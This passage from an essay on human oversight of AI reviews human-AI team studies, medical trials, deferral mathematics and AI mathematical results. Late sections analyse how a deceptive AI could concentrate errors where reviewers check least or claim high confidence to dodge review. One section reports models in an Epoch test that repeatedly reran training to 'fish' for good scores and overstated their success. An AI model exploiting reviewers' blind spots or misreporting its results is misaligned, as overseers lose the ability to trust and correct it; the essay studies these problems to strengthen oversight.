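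Results varied a lot around the average, and some teams did outperform both partners. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Li and Steyvers, cites an earlier review in which 16 of 53 studies found such teams. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, points out that the average loss in the 2024 meta-analysis disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

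The loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 review. Across 54 experiments, the average loss against the better partner was 0.35, or 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples of the work, so some entries may be wrong. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

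The most relevant result for superhuman systems is the loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger alone. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Giving the final decision to the weaker partner will usually reduce accuracy, even if both partners are equally good at knowing when to defer. Experiments in which the AI made the final decision could separate these explanations.

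### Creation tasks

The positive result for creation tasks is the meta-analysis's most encouraging finding for anyone relying on human creativity, but it is based on only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero. The category is also broad, covering any task with an open-ended response. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives summarising social media posts and answering questions in a chat as examples, alongside generating new images.

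The gain may also have little to do with creation. In creation tasks, the teams did better than the AI alone by 1.07 and better than people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually the stronger partner. In decision tasks the reverse held, with gains of 0.22 over the AI and 0.65 over people. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed task type and relative strength separately, so we can't tell from their results whether creation tasks favour teams or whether people were simply better than the AI of 2020 to 2023 at those tasks. If people were better, the gain should shrink as AI improves.

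An early draft of the paper illustrates this problem. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the draft included experiments in which people writing web pages with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did better than either people or GPT-3 alone. One reviewer replied that GPT-4 could already code faster and better than many people, and suspected that the gain had disappeared. The researchers dropped the experiments from the paper, so the file doesn't show whether the reviewer was right. But *AutoAnalysis* suggests that people have lost their lead, since it finds that people and generative AI now do about equally well alone on creation tasks.

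### Three trials with doctors

Medicine has some of the most careful experiments with language models, partly because doctors can work on real past cases whose diagnosis is known.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Without knowing which group an answer came from, graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might have helped, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial didn't test any explanation.

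In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors and a more structured procedure. GPT-4 and the doctor each assessed the case. GPT-4 then listed where the two assessments disagreed and criticised both. Some doctors saw GPT-4's assessment before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

The newest of the three trials, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used GPT-5. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave complex kidney cases to 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

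| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The AI working alone scored highest in all three trials. In the second, its lead over the teams was not statistically significant, but the researchers graded only 30 answers from the AI alone, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

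The improvement from the first trial to the second suggests that procedure matters, as Kasparov thought in chess. But experience may explain some of the improvement. In the first trial, 16% of the doctors used language models every week, compared with 39% in the second, about a year later.

The benefit also varies with the task. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. MedPage Today (2026) reports a rheumatology trial in which a medical model approved in Europe saved time but did not improve accuracy.

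None of these teams achieved synergy. In the kidney trial, a doctor who copied every answer from GPT-5 would have scored well above the real team. Other teams may be exceptions. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports on a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which Lam and colleagues found that input from doctors improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases.

The label "AI alone" is also slightly misleading. Goh and colleagues caution that doctors had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4 could examine a patient and decide what to record.

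### How teams lose accuracy

#### Rejecting good advice

In the kidney trial, doctors first answered alone and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that the ability to recognise a correct suggestion may limit such teams more than the model's accuracy does.

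The trial doesn't establish that doctors were much better at resisting bad advice, because we don't know how many times a doctor with the right answer faced a wrong suggestion. Only 1 of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but the 69 seem to include the cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. They make up about a quarter of all the responses in that arm, and about a quarter of the doctors' first answers were right.

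Before seeing the AI's suggestions, the doctors with AI also gave fewer right answers than the doctors without it, 25% compared with 37%, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. The gap may be chance, or doctors who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first answer. If so, the prospect of AI advice weakened the independent judgement that a check depends on.

#### Accepting bad advice

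Overreliance is easiest to see when researchers control the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors trained in AI. Half received correct recommendations from a language model and scored 84.9% on average. The other half received recommendations that sometimes contained errors, and averaged 73.3%.

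The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than following bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes clearer evidence of harm from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Doctors can therefore trust AI too little in one experiment and too much in another. A general instruction to trust it more or less would fix one problem but worsen the other, so doctors need a way to tell good advice from bad.

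#### Explanations

Explanations might provide this, because a doctor who can see the AI's reasoning can look for the faulty step. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

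The radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice do not support this very well. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw little or no explanation. The reasoning evidently did not make them much better at rejecting errors. Some of its benefit may come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. A regression that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the reasoning, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases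 that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Doctors normally weigh alternatives in a similar way, so the format may have made the advice look more careful than it was.

#### Influence in the other direction

The AI can also copy the person. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to form its own view before considering the doctor's, then compared 58 of its assessments, half of them written after it had received the doctor's answers. GPT-4 listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them, and in 3% of matched cases where it hadn't.

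GPT-4's agreement with a doctor is less informative when she has already told it her diagnoses. If it confirms all three, she may take that as independent support, although it has partly repeated what she told it. An overseer who mentions her suspicions before asking an AI for its opinion runs the same risk.

### What helped

#### Feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten told participants the right answer after each case.

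Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. In those cases, the average effect compared with the better partner alone was −0.31 without feedback (interval −0.48 to −0.11) and +0.30 with it, though that interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. People may need to see when an explanation has misled them before they can use the next one well.

The evidence is tentative, because only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both features and no study assigned feedback at random. Berger and colleagues also looked at individual responses in three studies and found that people learned to follow a better AI over time if they had useful signals. This brings a team's score closer to the AI's, but it does not show that people can catch the AI's mistakes. Feedback also requires someone who knows the right answer, and on superhuman tasks there may be nobody who does until much later.

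#### Confidence

Li and Steyvers studied a related skill that they call *metacognitive sensitivity*, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. One way to measure it is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the person's confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

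One study used data from 145 people and 20 versions of image-recognition models that had classified the same distorted photographs. For each image, a statistical rule used each partner's confidence to estimate how likely that partner was to be right, then took the answer with the higher chance. A less accurate partner sometimes produced a better team than a more accurate one if its confidence was a better indication of whether its answer was right.

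This is encouraging for human checks, because it means people can contribute without being as accurate as the AI. But when one partner was very inaccurate, the result depended mainly on the other's accuracy. The participants also never had to decide when to defer, because the rule determined this from each partner's record on images with known answers. An overseer of a superhuman system would have to build such a record first. In chess, even a manager trained on thousands of results could not find the weaker program's good moves once the stronger one was far ahead.

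#### Dividing the work

People and AI can also avoid choosing between two answers by each doing a different part of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. *AutoAnalysis* has more data and finds that dividing the work is associated with more synergy. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they tested many factors and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

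Dividing the work may give a team its best results, but it does little for oversight. If the AI handles the cases it is better at and nobody reviews them, the team's average can rise while its worst errors go unchecked.

#### Training and presentation

Training has produced mixed results. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a poorer country in which doctors who had completed a course on using AI scored 71.4% with it, and those without it scored 42.6%. But the doctors who did worse with flawed recommendations had also received AI training, so a course may help people use good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

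Another common suggestion is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this order had no clear advantage. Doctors who saw GPT-4's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, perhaps because GPT-4 was usually right and seeing its assessment early made them more likely to follow it. Changing what the AI shows may work better. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict.

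### Rare errors, unfamiliar cases and deception

The reviewer who doubted the coding experiments also objected that average accuracy hardly reflects rare failures, even though an error rate as low as 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this point in the published paper.

The experiments are too small to test whether people catch such failures. If an AI makes a certain kind of error once in 1,000 cases, the chance that a typical set of 30 cases contains none is $0.999^{30}$, or about 97%. Researchers can plant errors instead, but participants then see errors far more often than they would at work and may become more alert. For example, a participant who has already caught two errors that morning may be more alert than a radiologist who has seen a tool give 500 correct answers in a row.

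*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human and AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The examples were unlike those the AI had trained on, so human creativity might have been expected to help. But the participants could only choose among fixed answers, which gave them little opportunity to reframe the problem.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of medical AI use fixed written cases rather than live consultations. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, order a test or notice that the patient is hiding something. An experiment that supplies all the facts in advance leaves out much of this work, so it could underestimate what people contribute.

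The lack of deception biases the results the other way. The AI systems in these experiments made mistakes, and in at least one trial the researchers planted them, but no system chose its errors to avoid detection. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify. A system trying to mislead its overseers could therefore give false answers only in the cases they find hardest to check.

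## When a weaker judge can improve a stronger one

When the AI was the stronger partner, the teams in these experiments usually did worse than the AI alone. But a less accurate person can reduce an AI's errors if she decides only the cases on which she is more likely than the AI to be right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the condition exactly. They consider a program that can either answer a case itself or hand it to an expert. Let $x$ be everything the program knows about the case, $Y$ the right answer and $M$ the expert's answer. To make as few errors as possible, the program should hand over the case only if

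$$P(M = Y \mid x) \ge \max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that the expert is right about this particular case, not her overall accuracy, and the right side is the same chance for the program's best answer. The expert may know things that are not in $x$, such as how ill a patient looks, so she can be the better choice even when the program uses its own data perfectly.

### A worked example

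Suppose an AI judges 1,000 cases. It is unsure about 100 of them and gets 40 of those wrong, and it gets 10 of the other 900 wrong, for a total of 50 errors. If a person who is 75% right on the unsure cases decides those instead, she makes 25 errors there, and the total falls to 35. This can happen even if she is far less accurate than the AI over all 1,000 cases.

Now suppose a better AI is right on 990 cases, and the person is right on only 55% of the few cases where the AI is still unsure. All the numbers in this example are invented.

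| | First AI | Better AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure cases | 100 | 20 |
| AI's errors on unsure cases | 40 | 8 |
| Person's errors on unsure cases | 25 | 9 |
| AI's errors on sure cases | 10 | 2 |
| Total errors, AI alone | 50 | 10 |
| Total errors, person decides unsure cases | 35 | 11 |

The person may be just as skilled as before, because the cases a better AI is still unsure about are probably harder for people too. Both AIs are right 60% of the time when unsure, so she has to beat 60% to improve on their answers, and at 55% she no longer does. Even if she had stayed at 75%, she would have removed only three errors instead of fifteen.

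The reviewer never sees the errors the AI makes when it is sure. Even if she decided every unsure case correctly, ten errors would remain with the first AI and two with the second. Letting her decide the sure cases too would not solve this, because she would have to be more accurate on them than the first AI, which gets about 98.9% right.

### The role of independent errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, distinguish two ways in which a person and an AI can differ. The *opportunity* is the share of cases on which the person is right and the AI is wrong. The *risk* is the share on which the AI is right and the person is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, the person's is $h$ and the correlation between their errors is $\varphi$, the opportunity is

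$$\Omega = h(1-a) - \varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,h(1-h)}$$

Suppose an AI is 95% accurate and a person is 75% accurate. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors. If the two judges' errors are independent ($\varphi = 0$), the person is right on about 38 of those 50 cases. That number falls to about 19 if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, and to practically none if it is 0.4. A fairly modest correlation can therefore eliminate the benefit of adding a weaker judge.

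Independent errors alone don't produce a gain either. Out of 1,000 cases, the same person would still be wrong on about 238 that the AI gets right. She can help only if someone can tell those cases from the 38 where she is right and the AI is wrong.

Shi and colleagues measured both quantities on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three online raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing correctly between them every time would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But across 260 set-ups, rules for choosing between people and AI scored on average 0.3 points below the better partner alone, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up with hindsight. They had also selected tasks on which models scored below 70%, so people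 would probably have much less room to improve on a superhuman system.

Assistance from Google's model Gemini raised the raters' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but it made their errors less independent of Gemini's. On the items Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so they were much worse at correcting its mistakes.

#### How far apart can the partners be?

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) combined people's and machines' classifications of distorted photographs. Li and Steyvers later reused these data. The statistical model gives each partner a strength, which measures how clearly its scores separate the right label from the wrong ones. It also estimates the correlation between two partners' scores, which was about 0.4 for a person and a machine and about 0.7 for two people or two machines.

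If the person has strength $d_H$, the machine has strength $d_M$ and their correlation is $\rho$, their formula for the combined strength $D$ can be rearranged as

$$D^2 = d_M^2 + \frac{(d_H - \rho\, d_M)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second term is what the person adds. Using the correlations above, the table applies the formula to a person of strength 1 and compares her with a second machine as strong as the first. The strengths are illustrative.

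| Machine alone | Machine with person | Machine with second machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| 2.0 | 2.01 | 2.17 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.71 |

When a person and a machine are equally strong, she helps it more than a second machine would. By 1.5 the second machine helps more, and at 2.5 she adds nothing. Above 2.5 the formula shows a small gain again, but only because an ideal combiner would use her answer to cancel out the noise she shares with the machine, no longer as advice. Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair as a success only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, and found that this required the person and the machine to have similar accuracy.

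A second machine is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, even after correcting for agreement expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, as long as that person's errors remain different from the AI's.

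People and AI models may not make very different errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's predictions with those of GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. The 0.96 probably overstates how similarly people and the models reason, since an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Asking the models to reason against the obvious view lowered both correlations, but only the one for experiments became negative.

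### Knowing when to overrule

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever partner is more confident can fail, even when both partners are perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated partner is right in 90% of the cases where it claims 90% confidence.

For example, suppose a person is 90% confident on each of 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 90. The AI disagrees with her on exactly the ten she gets wrong, with 80% confidence. If the team follows the more confident partner, it gets the wrong answer every time the two disagree. The AI can still be calibrated if it makes enough mistakes at 80% confidence on questions outside this set. The team could discover the problem only from a record of who was right when they disagreed.

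The theorem covers every fixed rule for turning the partners' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner, in some situations it does worse than the *less* accurate partner. The only exception it allows is for the other partner to overrule the default one when certain. This certainty has to be justified, and 95% confidence is not enough. A chess player who can show that every route into a fortress is closed comes close to meeting this standard, but a player who merely dislikes the engine's move does not.

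People can also lose accuracy by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent of what she already knows. An ideal decision-maker would improve on the AI as long as she knew something it didn't, but as the AI's information becomes more precise relative to hers, this person eventually does worse than the AI alone. In one version of the model, this happens once the AI's information is about 5.7 times as precise as hers if she already has 10% of it, or 1.5 times as precise if she already has 45%.

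### Rare harms

All these results treat every error as equally bad. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that an AI produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are dangerous. A reviewer catches 20 of the dangerous ones and raises about 2,000 false alarms.

If nobody reviewed the outputs and all of them went through, 99.9% of the decisions would be right. With the reviewer, there are 80 missed dangers and 2,000 false alarms, so only about 97.9% are right. She has lowered average accuracy by two percentage points. But if preventing one harm is worth $H$ and a false alarm costs $F$, her alarms pay for themselves when

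$$20H > 2{,}000F, \quad\text{or}\quad H > 100F$$

If each false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, 100 of them take about 17 hours, which is worthwhile if the harm is a patient's death. At one minute per output, her own review takes longer, about 83 hours for each harm she prevents. She does have insight into which outputs are dangerous, since flagging the same number at random would catch only about two.

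As the AI improves and produces fewer dangerous outputs, the reviewer raises more false alarms for each one she catches. If only 10 of the 100,000 outputs were dangerous and her rates stayed the same, she would catch two, and preventing one harm would have to outweigh about 1,000 false alarms for her review to be worthwhile.

Her catch rate would probably fall as well. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among radiologists. They added 50 cancer cases to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and the radiologists missed a much higher proportion of them than when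 reading the same cases in a set where half had cancer.

These misses can be partly corrected. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, people miss rare targets mainly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, not because they become worse at telling targets from other objects. In some experiments, a short practice session with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. A company could similarly plant dangerous outputs in a reviewer's queue, though the reviewer would probably raise more false alarms too.

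Independent errors are especially valuable when harms are rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83.1%. But if the same harmless feature always misleads them both, the chance stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

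### Errors that people cannot see

The reviewer in the example catches a fifth of the dangerous outputs on average, but the rate may vary widely between kinds of danger. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that people cannot detect by reviewing outputs alone. Training can make such errors a larger share of the remaining errors, even if the AI does not intend to hide anything.

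Suppose the 100 dangerous outputs are of two kinds, 50 of each, and the reviewer catches 40% of the first kind and none of the second. She catches 20 in total. The developers then train the AI on her corrections until it stops producing the first kind. The AI is now safer, with 50 dangerous outputs instead of 100, but she catches none of them, so her record looks the same as if the AI had become perfectly safe.

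Methods that require less of the reviewer can fail in the same way. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes using specialists who cannot identify the right answer but can rule out a wrong one, as when a cardiologist says that an illness is unrelated to the heart. In a simple version with five possible answers, each specialist rules out one of the four wrong answers at random. An AI that is wrong 12% of the time will choose the ruled-out answer in 3% of cases, so researchers can estimate its accuracy from that rate. But if the AI's mistakes are always answers that no specialist can rule out, it will never choose a ruled-out answer, and its estimated accuracy will be 100%.

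An AI that intended to cause harm could seek out such gaps. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of one kind of dangerous output, 20% of another and 1% of a third. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 27%, but an AI that knew the reviewers' weaknesses would produce only the third kind. It could also report high confidence in its harmful outputs. Under the rule in the first worked example, the AI's confidence determines what the person sees, so she would see none of these outputs.

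Shi and colleagues found that in tasks involving deception, human raters were right relatively often where the AI judge was wrong. This gives some grounds for hope, although two of the methods for choosing between the human and AI judgments missed many of the same corrections, and the raters judged a fixed set of examples rather than a system that was adapting to them.

Reviewing some outputs at random would stop an AI from avoiding review by claiming to be confident. If a company reviewed 1% of all outputs and its reviewers recognised 20% of the dangerous ones they saw, the chance of catching at least one of 100 dangerous outputs would be $1 - 0.998^{100}$, or about 18%. If the AI produced only dangerous outputs of a kind that reviewers recognise 1% of the time, the chance would be about 1%.

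## 2023 to 2026: who chooses and frames the problem

A reviewer who samples an AI's outputs is judging answers to questions that someone else set. Many people expect humans to go on setting the questions even after AI overtakes them at answering. This is hard to test as it stands, because setting a question involves several different abilities. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers from 1742, can illustrate four of them:

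- **Choosing a problem:** deciding that sums of primes are worth years of study.
- **Stating it precisely:** writing down that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.
- **Generating approaches:** thinking of methods that might prove it.
- **Judging results:** deciding which proofs, partial results and failures matter.

An AI could be better than people at some of these skills and worse at others. The skills also differ in how much they help with oversight. Someone who chose a problem well may still be unable to spot a mistake in the solution.

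### Generating approaches

Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. Si and colleagues cautioned that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed a second study in which researchers would carry out the ideas.

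For that study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each turned a randomly assigned idea into a finished project, and reviewers scored the results. The table shows the change in average score from idea to project, on a 1-to-10 scale, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Measure | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
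| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments were run, reviewers scored the model's ideas higher on effectiveness than the experts' ideas, by 6.00 to 4.83. Once the results were in, the model's ideas scored lower, by 4.13 to 4.78. This final difference was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed it idea by idea, so the experts' ideas were not clearly better. But the study does show that the first reviewers, who had to guess how the experiments would turn out, overrated the model's ideas. Someone approving an AI's research plans would have to make the same kind of guess.

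The model in these studies dates from 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave newer models a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the group asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for training language models, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. The target was to match the gain from a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved none of that gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its method slowing training, though even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

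Both models reported more success than they had. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The researchers caught this because they could read the transcripts and were willing to check every result. Here people did check a capable system, though they relied on careful reading more than on originality.

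The test compares the models with a single paper, published because its method worked. Most researchers given the same task and computing time would probably fall short of it too. The models were therefore well behind a successful human idea, but not necessarily behind a typical researcher.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable safety failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

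A clear measure of success can't be the whole explanation for this difference, because Epoch's task had one too. Epoch's comparison was also with a published success, while the safety study's was with a group of researchers' ideas. In the safety study, people had already decided which behaviours were failures and how to measure them. If a measure of deception misses some forms of it, an agent can improve the score while leaving those forms untouched. Beating the researchers' ideas on the measure doesn't show that an agent would notice what the measure misses.

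#### New approaches in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can generate approaches. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One of them concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the version for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula. The model's proof does not need such a definition, and we would call this reframing the problem if a person had done it.

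Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised his own technique in the solutions to two of the problems. The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems could hardly be further apart. People developed the technique, but recognising where else it would work is a large part of what mathematicians mean by creativity.

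Most of the AI's successes are not counterexamples, which might take more patience than insight to find. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found about the same share for AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter for human results over the past decade.

### When everyone gets ideas from the same place

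A model can produce good individual ideas but too few different ones. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each topic. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 remained.

People who use a model can inherit some of this sameness. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, which gave each writer a reason to use the model, but those stories were more similar to each other. Professional Go players' openings converged in much the same way.

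For oversight, the loss of variety can matter more than the gain in quality. Suppose ten people review an AI's plan, and each has a 20% chance of noticing its fatal flaw. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If all ten instead work from the same model's list of possible objections and add nothing, they will catch the flaw only if it is on the list, so the model would need about an 89% chance of listing it for the group to be as safe as before.

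Few researchers have compared the whole range of ideas that models and people produce. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines whether models' ideas are distributed like those in papers written by people. This is the right comparison for oversight because a set of ideas can score well on average while leaving out whole areas that people would have explored. But the paper concerns models working alone. The story experiment is closer to a person reviewing AI work with AI help, although writing a story is very different from looking for a flaw in a plan.

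### Who picked the mathematical problems

People have chosen almost all the problems that AI is known for solving. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that, as of August, AI's greatest mathematical successes were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. In October OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt.

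In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes the new routine from a mathematician's point of view. Someone finds an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down, pastes it into a model, adds some encouragement and waits an hour or two. This person contributes very little. Most of the human creativity went into posing the problem, perhaps decades earlier.

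djbinder's count shows how quickly AI is working through these problems. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, 32 were resolved in about six months of 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. On 20 November the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important of them all, fell to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models. Nobody needed creativity in 2026 to see that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving.

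We cannot judge from these counts whether AI is good at choosing problems, because every problem on the list was famous before AI solved it. But the counts suggest that the question will soon matter more. If models solve well-known problems faster than mathematicians pose new ones, progress will depend on who can pose good problems.

OpenAI's release gives a few hints about how problems are chosen and framed. Leech and colleagues estimate that the company presented 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. A person or an AI system had to decide which special cases were worth proving. The best example is a theorem related to the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The model proved a weaker result that excludes these zeros from a quarter of the strip in which they could lie. The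 number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis.

A person may well have suggested that target, since OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs and this result did not come from its standard procedure. If the model picked the target itself, it showed good judgement about what to attempt.

Models have also started to rank problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) asks several language models to compare problems in pairs and combines their judgements into a ranking by importance. ProofAtlas notes that the ranking is not an expert consensus. Leech and colleagues use it to report that OpenAI's apparent proofs cover 90 of the top 500, so AI judgement already affects how people measure AI's achievements. But ranking problems that people have already posed is much easier than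 finding an important question that nobody has asked.

#### Authority and insight

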